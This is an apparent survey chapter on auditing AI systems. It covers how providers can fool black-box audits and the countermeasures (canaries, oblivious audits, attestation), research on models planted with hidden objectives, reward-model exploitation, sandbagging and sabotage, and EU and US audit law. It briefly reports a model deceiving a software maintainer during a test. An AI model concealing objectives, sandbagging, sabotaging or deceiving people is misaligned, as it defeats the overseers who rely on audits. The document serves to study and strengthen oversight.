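The auditor can also compare the audit answers with those that ordinary users get. In the two-source simulation by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a system that predicted people's incomes gave women a favourable answer only 24% as often as men, and the standard required at least 80%. The provider could appear to pass by changing about a third of its unfavourable answers to women in the audit. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries to check the audit answers against the public interface, it detected the deception 70% of the time. With about 340 checks, it detected the deception every time.

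The two sources don't have to match perfectly. The simulated public interface did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Even an honest provider would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks, and only a count well above that is suspicious. The auditor has to estimate this error rate independently, because a provider could exaggerate it to cover the mismatches caused by its own alterations.

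For a chatbot, the second source could be the public app. It could also be conversations that users have donated, which record answers given before any audit began. A mismatch doesn't prove deception. Claude's developer interface and app can have different safeguards, for example, and a provider may have updated the model since the donated conversations took place.

The second source can be difficult to get. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), neither TikTok nor Meta was giving researchers adequate access to public data. The comparison also fails if the provider recognises the auditor in the public interface too.

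### Looking like an ordinary customer

Some of the cheapest tests for changes in a model send the single letter "x" every hour, which few customers do, so providers can easily recognise them. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this by using ordinary user messages.

*AgentProv* (2026) describes an audit that gives a model everyday tasks involving tools and checks which tools it chooses. A provider that recognised those tasks, and knew how the genuine model responds to each, could serve a cheaper model and still pass. The provider couldn't prepare for tasks it had never seen, and the audit detected the cheaper model on those. New tasks take very little effort to write, so an auditor can keep replacing old ones.

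*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) proposes a way to audit a reseller without sending it special requests. The auditor takes the reseller's replies from a normal conversation and asks the official service to answer at the same points, several times each. A reply that doesn't fit among the official ones suggests a different model. With four official answers at each of four points, or 16 extra requests to the official service, the method detected 82% of substitutes for closed models. It can't detect deception by the official service, because it uses that service's answers as the reference.

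A provider may recognise an auditor even when the requests are worded like ordinary ones. A new account that sends thousands of requests from a university network stands out whatever the requests contain. Fairness audits are especially conspicuous when they use pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Auditors can spread their requests over many accounts and network addresses, but this takes work and may break the provider's terms.

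Many audit methods depend on the provider not recognising the auditor's requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which checks randomly chosen requests, treats a 1% chance per check of detecting a dishonest answer as sufficient. At that rate, 300 checks have a 95% chance of detecting at least one, but only if the provider can't tell which requests the auditor sent.

### Canary queries

A canary query is an audit question for which the auditor already knows what answer the system gives its users, whether or not that answer is correct. An auditor might learn it by submitting the same loan application through the public website a week earlier. If the system gives a different answer during the audit, the provider needs to explain why.

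Suppose the provider alters *m* of the *n* answers in an audit that contains *k* canaries. Let *q* be the chance that a canary looks like any other question to the provider. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one altered answer as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

Each canary has a chance of *qm*/*n* of being one of the altered answers, and the formula subtracts from 1 the chance that all *k* of them miss. For the two altered answers in 400, with perfectly disguised canaries (*q* = 1), 20 canaries give

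$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{400}\right)^{20} \approx 0.10$$

or a 10% chance of detection. With 100 canaries the chance is 39%. The formula treats canaries as independent draws, which slightly understates the chance when they make up much of the audit. An exact count shows that a 95% chance would take 311 canaries among the 400 questions. An auditor who already knew that many of the system's answers would hardly need an audit.

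Canaries are much better at catching large deceptions than small ones. To hide a gap of 0.10, the provider has to alter 20 answers, and 20 canaries would have a 64% chance of catching at least one of them. If the provider could recognise half of the canaries, that chance would fall to 40%.

### Oblivious audits

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose making the provider answer a large set of questions without learning which ones the auditor will examine. Their protocol works as follows:

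1. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers. If it changes any of them later, the auditor can tell.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random part of the set, adds a few canaries, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

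The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without revealing which entry was read. Suppose the provider's answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 with each number encrypted. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which the encryption lets it do without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted 1, the third answer, and only the auditor can read it. Since the provider did the same arithmetic with all four answers, it can't tell which one the auditor wanted.

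A provider that can't find the audited questions has to alter answers across the whole set. The researchers prove that it can pass with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* by altering

$$m = \left(|d|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}$$

answers, where *N*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set and *d* is now the gap across that set. The square root is a safety margin, because a random selection may happen to show a larger gap than the full set.

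The theorem shows that this many changes are enough, but fewer might also work. In the loan example, with *δ* at 5%, the margin alone is 0.21, about twice the permitted gap, so the provider couldn't reach the theorem's target.

A direct estimate is more informative. Suppose the candidate set contains 2,000 applications, half from each group, with the same gap of 0.11. To have a 95% chance of passing a random audit of 400, the provider would have to alter about 83 answers. That is about 4% of the set, compared with 0.5% when it knew the questions, so the chance of catching it with 20 canaries rises from 10% to about 57%. But a provider willing to fail the audit half the time would need to alter only 10 answers, which is again 0.5% of the set, so the chance of catching it would stay at 10%.

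The researchers calculated the effect for seven combinations of dataset and group, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. With 50 canaries, the chances of detection in three of them were:

| Decision and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

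The chance of detection roughly doubles when it starts low. But in all seven cases, the provider in the oblivious audit alters about as many answers as it would take to remove the whole gap, so the improvement depends on the provider being very cautious. Both audits do poorly on hate speech because the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data and the gap is tiny, so the provider can hide it with very few changes.

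Retrieval is fast. A table of about a million yes-or-no answers takes up 128 kibibytes, and reading one entry from a table that size took about a millisecond. With a table of eight gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the preparation and the work of answering every candidate question beforehand.

An oblivious audit needs the provider's cooperation, so in practice a regulator must be able to require it. The results also apply only to questions like those in the candidate set. The provider could still answer the whole set with a model that its users never see. Canaries offer some protection against this. Attestation, which is technical proof that a stated model produced an output, would address it more directly. The researchers also consider letting the auditor send encrypted questions to the model. This would remove the need for a shared list, but running a model on encrypted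 data is still very slow.

### From yes-or-no decisions to open-ended text

These results apply most directly to language models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as when screening job applications. The impossibility result also holds for open-ended text, since it doesn't depend on the form of the answers. Once a grader has marked each answer as acceptable or not, the number a provider must replace to hide a failure can be calculated in the same way. If 12 of 400 answers are harmful and the limit is 2%, or 8 answers, the provider has to replace only four.

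Canaries are much harder to use with text, because a chatbot can give the same user a different answer each time. Suppose it gives users a harmful answer to some question 2% of the time and gives auditors only safe ones. An auditor who asks the question once by each route will almost always see two safe answers. To detect the difference, the auditor would need to collect hundreds of answers from each route and compare the two sets with a two-sample test.

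Oblivious audits could handle text in principle. A set of 100,000 answers of four kilobytes each takes up about 400 megabytes, well within the table sizes the researchers timed, although reading a long answer takes more work than reading a yes or no. At one cent per answer, the provider would spend $1,000 generating the set. The bigger obstacle is that the provider and the auditor have to list every question in advance, which rules out most tests of agents and any conversation in which the auditor's next question depends on the last answer.

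Choosing questions more cleverly may not help much either. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that can swap its model after an audit as long as the new one gives the same answers to the audited questions. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling for measuring an approval gap, because the model's answers to the audited questions don't limit how it can answer the rest. The experiments used much smaller models that classify tables of data, but large language models are also extremely flexible, so the result may apply to them too.

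### Auditors who work for the provider

Several auditors may need to work together because none has enough realistic questions alone. Hospitals, for example, could each test a model on their own patients' records and share only the totals. But the others can't check a hospital's total without seeing the private records behind it, and one of the auditors may secretly be working for the provider.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few dishonest auditors can hide a model's bias. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors tested a language model that flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Adding two dishonest auditors, who reported invented totals no larger than those of the biggest honest auditor, made the model look fair. Adding a third pushed the measured gap past zero.

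Ignoring unusual totals would also exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients. Auditopus instead has every auditor send a fixed number of queries in each of several rounds, and gives less weight to auditors whose results are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. Honest auditors should be consistent because they keep sampling from the same records, while dishonest ones have to keep adjusting their totals to cancel out everyone else's. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small error can change the verdict.

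The system assumes that someone has approved every auditor in advance, that the dishonest ones don't coordinate with each other, and that the provider can't recognise the honest auditors' queries. The second assumption seems the weakest, because a provider that recruited several auditors could easily coordinate them itself. A dishonest auditor could also do damage without inventing any numbers, since leaking the list of canaries or the private collection of likely answers would defeat the defences that depend on them.

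### Why providers want to know who is testing them

Secret testing would make many of these problems easier to solve, but auditors often can't stay anonymous. Regulators' auditors currently have to notify platforms before an audit, according to the 2025 study of prior knowledge by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues.

Providers also have good reasons to ask who is testing their models. A test of whether a model will help make a biological weapon looks like an attempt to make one, and a provider should block a stranger who tries it. Some tests need special permission, such as UK AISI's hacking exercises, which ran with the usual safeguards off. A burst of automated requests can come from an auditor, but also from a reseller or from a competitor trying to copy the model.

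An auditor can combine both approaches by running the sensitive tests from an identified account, then sending a random sample of the harmless questions from ordinary accounts and comparing the answers. The auditor could ask the provider to explain any clear difference. However, this comparison would miss a provider that gives auditors special treatment only on dangerous requests, which an anonymous tester can't safely send.

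## What access beyond questions and answers adds

A system's answers can show that it misbehaves, but they seldom show why, how many people it has affected, or whether the provider knew. Finding these things out requires other evidence, most of which the provider holds.

| Access | A question it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Has the model shifted slightly since last week? | The cause, and whether the shift matters |
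| Old snapshots | Did the previous version also fail a test written today? | How the prompts and filters around it differed at the time |
| Documentation and training data | Did the developer train the model on the test questions, or on examples of the fault? | What the model learned from them |
| Weights and internal activity | Does the model have knowledge or abilities that its answers hide? | How often these matter in real use |
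| Production logs | How often did a known failure reach users? | Failures that nobody recognised or that haven't happened yet |
| Staff interviews | Did people follow the written release procedure? | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |

Critics could retest GPT-4 with composite numbers in 2023 only because OpenAI was still serving the March snapshot. Only Anthropic's own records could show how many requests Claude's routing bug had affected. Testing Grok's answers could not have revealed that an employee had edited its prompt without asking anyone.

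### The case that outputs are not enough

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models relied mainly on black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. No finite set of questions can rule out a failure without some assumption about the unasked questions. Srivastava's lower bounds later quantified this problem.

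An auditor with access to a model's weights can search for failures more efficiently. Software can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, then keep the changes that raise it. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, were first developed this way on models whose weights anyone could download.

The auditor can also train the model a little further. Safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and training on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back. This matters if someone steals the weights or if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model. Testing the model without its filters also shows whether the model or a filter is refusing a request.

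Casper and colleagues hoped that internal evidence could help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Sample answers can only reveal examples of pandering. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. However, a poor classifier could fail even if the information were there.

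*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because it gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, because an auditor who studies the weights but never queries the live service will miss an altered prompt or a faulty router. However, Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and did not compare the success of auditors with different levels of access.

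### The search for a planted objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their experiment built on a common training method in which a second model, the reward model, scores a language model's answers. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes to get higher scores.

The researchers planted this objective. They trained a model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned to seek high scores in general rather than just a few habits. They also trained it to hide the objective when questioned.

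Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted or how. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret.

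This is good evidence that the extra access helped, although the single black-box team might have failed for other reasons. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also contained documents that described the errors outright. If a model developed a similar objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

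*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and examining internal activity were again the key tools. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

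### Newer evidence on looking inside

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) challenge the insufficiency argument most directly in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 versions of an open model and trained those versions not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each version with different tools and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

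The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write varied fragments of text, which the target continued without the usual conversation formatting. No tool that read or altered internal activity did as well, and one intended to make the target more honest lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the target began reporting faults it didn't have.

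However, the best tools needed control over the raw text that goes into the model, which a provider's ordinary chat endpoint may not allow. Their advantage also largely disappeared on the hardest targets, where the researchers had planted a behaviour through example conversations and used their stronger method of training the model to conceal it. On those targets, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. None of the tools searched the training data, although doing so had been very useful in the original game.

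In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when internal tools add anything to a model's own explanations. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, each using up to four of ten facts about a case. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

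Tests on planted behaviours may make internal tools look better or worse than they are. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different training methods to plant the same harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often the models showed them. How easily internal tools could find a habit still varied greatly. Habits built into a normal stage of training were often harder to find than those added afterwards, which suggests that many earlier tests were too easy. Results also vary with the behaviour being sought. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an auditor find racial bias in medical models, but one of them made age bias harder to find. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

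Access beyond questions and answers matters much more when a model hides its abilities. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), black-box checks failed to identify such models, internal probes were more promising but easy to mislead, and brief training on correct answers helped most.

Outputs can be enough when a model doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two harmless ones. A researcher reading test conversations identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of other conversations obscured the incriminating ones. Some of the test conversations included the model's private reasoning, which outsiders often can't see.

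Interpretability is currently better at suggesting what to test than at ruling out problems. An auditor who finds a suspicious internal feature can investigate it with further questions, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model has no problems.

### How many samples a probe needs

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect some condition, such as the presence of a trigger. Srivastava gives a number of samples that would be enough to estimate a system's average harm in real use with a probe's help:

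$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

The auditor needs *m* inputs from real use and another *m* from the test data. *r* is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *η* is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The probe's quality, *γ*, is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

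For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, *γ* is 0.8. If *r* and *η* are both 0.05, the auditor needs about 62,000 inputs from each source. Halving *γ* would quadruple the number of inputs needed.

The result assumes that the inputs are independent, that the trigger is either present or absent, and that the auditor knows the probe's error rates and can sample real use. Measuring those error rates requires examples of the trigger, which an auditor may not have.

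The proof also has a gap, because its correction for the probe's mistakes leaves out how common the trigger is. For example, with the same probe, if the trigger appears in 10% of inputs and the model fails exactly when it is present, the correction estimates the average harm on trigger inputs at about 0.56, but the true value is 1. The formula is therefore a rough guide at best, and the true average is probably higher than its estimate when triggers are rare in the tests.

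Someone who can sample real use may not need a probe. Grading about 740 real answers would give the same precision, if the grader can recognise the harm. Probes are more useful for conditions that don't show in the answer.

### Proving which model answered

Users learn little from an audit of the weights if the provider serves them a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well outsiders could detect a swap. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of a quantized copy were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The MMD test, a statistical comparison of outputs, could detect some compressed models, but not when the provider sent only 20% of requests to them. Comparing logprobs was more sensitive, but a provider can withhold them.

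Newer tests are much better at detecting when a provider swaps one model for a different one, as Miao and colleagues showed with five short prompts. A compressed copy of the same model is harder to detect when the provider uses it for only a fraction of requests. Attestation instead has the provider prove what it ran.

Verifying which model a provider runs usually starts with a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. The provider puts the weights file through a hash function, which takes very little computation and turns the file into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing a single weight would change the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. Publishing it therefore commits the provider to one exact model without disclosing the weights, but it doesn't prove that the endpoint runs that model.

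Secure hardware can supply the missing link. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, offer a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects the software and data inside it from outside changes. A typical check works like this:

1. The provider loads the weights and the inference software into the isolated area.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
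3. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.
4. Software inside the area signs each answer, so the user can tell that the answer came from there.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure version slows a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the model produced about 3% less text per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, it produced 15% less text per second. These slowdowns are modest, although the test didn't cover the largest models, which run across many chips. The bigger obstacle is getting providers to adopt the system. Users also need to be able to inspect the inference software for its fingerprint to be useful to them.

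The proof covers only what is inside the isolated area. If the provider adds a hidden instruction before the request reaches that area, the signature will still be valid, so the signature should cover the full input as well as the answer. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a trusted chip. The provider commits to its weights, then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it from the stated input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes much more computation than producing the answer, an overhead that Cai and colleagues described as substantial for large language models. Like a hardware signature, the proof doesn't reveal an instruction that the provider added to the input, unless the user can check the whole input.

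An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can recompute a random sample of live answers. If the provider uses a substitute for 5% of requests, a sample of 59 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one from the substitute. Checking a finished answer is usually faster than generating it, because the copy can process all its tokens at once. But Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two open models on 100 prompts, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly. The auditor therefore has to allow for small differences, and may miss a substitute that is only a lightly compressed version of the model.

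Attestation can connect an audit to the live service. If the fingerprints match, the auditors studied the same weights that the service uses, and the provider can't have given them a better model to examine. Attestation doesn't show that the model is safe, because a provider could prove which model it serves even if that model has a dangerous trigger.

### Secrecy, security and privacy

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. Competitors could learn trade secrets, stolen weights would let anyone run a model without its safeguards, and production logs contain users' private conversations. Some companies also deny that deeper access is useful. In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues, who quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

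Casper and colleagues' main reply is that auditors can study the weights without receiving a copy. An auditor can send an analysis program to a special interface, which runs it on the provider's servers and returns the results. In one version of these supervised queries, the auditor first develops the program on a mock model. The interface still has to restrict what it returns, since some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes about particular requests.

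Auditors who need freer access could work in a secure room at the company. International nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors handle confidential records under strict contracts. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

Access can also come in stages, starting with queries and documents and going deeper when the risk or an early finding justifies it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only a few members of the team, and using AI to summarise what the company can't share directly. Summaries could protect users' privacy too, though they can hide rare failures, as Clio's do.

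These measures address concerns about leaks better than they protect the auditor's independence. A provider that runs every query sees every test and could use them to prepare for the next audit. An auditor working in a secure room depends on the provider's machines and needs a way to check that the model there is the one users get. Without a legal right of access, auditors may have to accept whatever terms the provider offers.

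### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell whether a statement such as "We found no evidence of dangerous abilities" is based on, for example, three weeks of queries or three years of inspections.

| Level | Typical access | Time and rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, reasoning text, token scores, some internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
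| 2, moderate | Some internal access, samples of training logs and data, interviews across the company | Months, $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | All weights and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years, several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
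| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, attested hardware, surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that even expert designers don't know |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They describe the cost figures as loose estimates. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits.

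The levels are a clear improvement on calling every engagement an "audit". But they mostly describe how much auditors can see and check, and more access doesn't guarantee that auditors will find more problems. The experiments with planted behaviours suggest that, for now, some of the most valuable additions at the higher levels may be training data, company records and interviews with staff, and that tools for reading the weights may add less.

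An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and black-box tests that need few resources can help show when that has happened.

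## What laws and voluntary accords require

Most AI laws impose duties when a company releases a model or when a serious accident occurs. The changes that outside testers detect usually happen between these events. For example, Claude's routing bug in August 2025 and the edits to Grok's prompt involved neither a new model nor an injury. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 would not have required Anthropic or xAI to tell a regulator about them.

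The European Union has one main law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that fills in some of its details. In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most capable models, called frontier models, while the federal government relies on agreements with AI companies. China requires public chatbots to pass a test before launch.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act's most detailed monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends on what a system is used for. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the covered uses, along with AI built into products such as medical devices. The same language model can be high-risk in a tool that ranks job applicants but not in one that drafts emails. Most of the duties fall on the company that puts the finished tool on the market,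 which often uses a model made by someone else.

Before release, the tool's maker must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance and document the results. After release, the maker must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. The tool must log events automatically, and the maker must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer or bank that uses the tool must also keep its logs, monitor the tool's performance and warn the maker about risks.

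The maker must report a serious incident to a national regulator within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that began to discriminate after an update could qualify. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

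This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring continuous monitoring, but it doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2, 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first AI Act standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

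The same amendment clarifies what a company can demand from the original supplier when it turns that supplier's AI system into a high-risk one. The supplier has to provide technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough.

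When a model is built into a high-risk tool, the Act requires the model's supplier and the toolmaker to agree in writing on information and technical access. The toolmaker could use this agreement to demand notice of every change to the model and a guaranteed period during which each snapshot stays available. The Act leaves those details to the two companies, so a small toolmaker negotiating with a large supplier may get very little.

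### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for violations since August 2, 2026. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document how it tested the model and what it found, keep this record current, and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The company must also describe the model's abilities and limits to developers who build on the model.

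Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Office can itself evaluate a model and demand access through an API or to the source code. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment gave the office a larger enforcement role. The maximum fine is again 3% of turnover or €15 million.

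The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific ones for the companies that sign it. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory completes a full risk assessment before release and sends the AI Office a report on the model. After release it has to:

- monitor the model and give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, in most cases including its reasoning text
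- refrain from legal retaliation against evaluators who follow basic rules
- send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions
- revise the report whenever something seriously undermines the case that the model is safe, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident

If the company causes that last situation itself by changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before the change goes live. This is an unusually strong rule about changes, but it covers only large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would not apply if a model became worse at arithmetic or more likely to invent court cases.

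The Code also sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay." Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

Companies don't have to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta refused in 2025. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act, because only formal European standards can do that. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models, according to a European Parliament briefing. The public sees only summaries of the safety reports, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks.

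### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

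SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require any particular test or any outside evaluator, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so in the report.

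The phrase "substantially modified" determines how far these requirements apply after a model's release, and each large developer sets its own threshold. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is big enough to disclose. Outsiders can at least read the explanation and complain if the threshold is too lenient, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to publish anything.

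Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition of an incident covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries caused by tampering with model weights or by loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

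Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project in July 2026 would probably have fallen outside that definition, because the model deceived the project's maintainer, not Anthropic, and nobody was hurt. The attack happened in a British test, so California's law may not have applied anyway, but the definition would exclude most such near misses wherever they happened. Near misses are some of the most useful reports a regulator could get for monitoring, since they show what can go wrong before anyone has been killed.

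New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow SB 53 closely, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Illinois and the question of who may audit

Illinois went further in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on what auditors can see, what records to keep and what to publish. Developers must also publish a safety framework, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and commented on the Illinois bill's wording, describes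 the main provisions in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 by November. Auditors who finished in May would have examined none of these models, but they could still have found weaknesses in the company's process for approving releases. Between audits, new information comes mainly from the transparency reports, which the company writes itself.

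California and Virginia have started to decide who counts as an auditor. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would check developers' safety claims. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027. None of the three laws requires a developer to hire an auditor.

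### Federal review before release

The federal government has no binding equivalent. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

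Officials briefed the leading companies on the resulting framework in August but did not plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but a source familiar with the briefing said that neither term was clearly defined. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that may be classified. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days, as close to launch-ready as possible.

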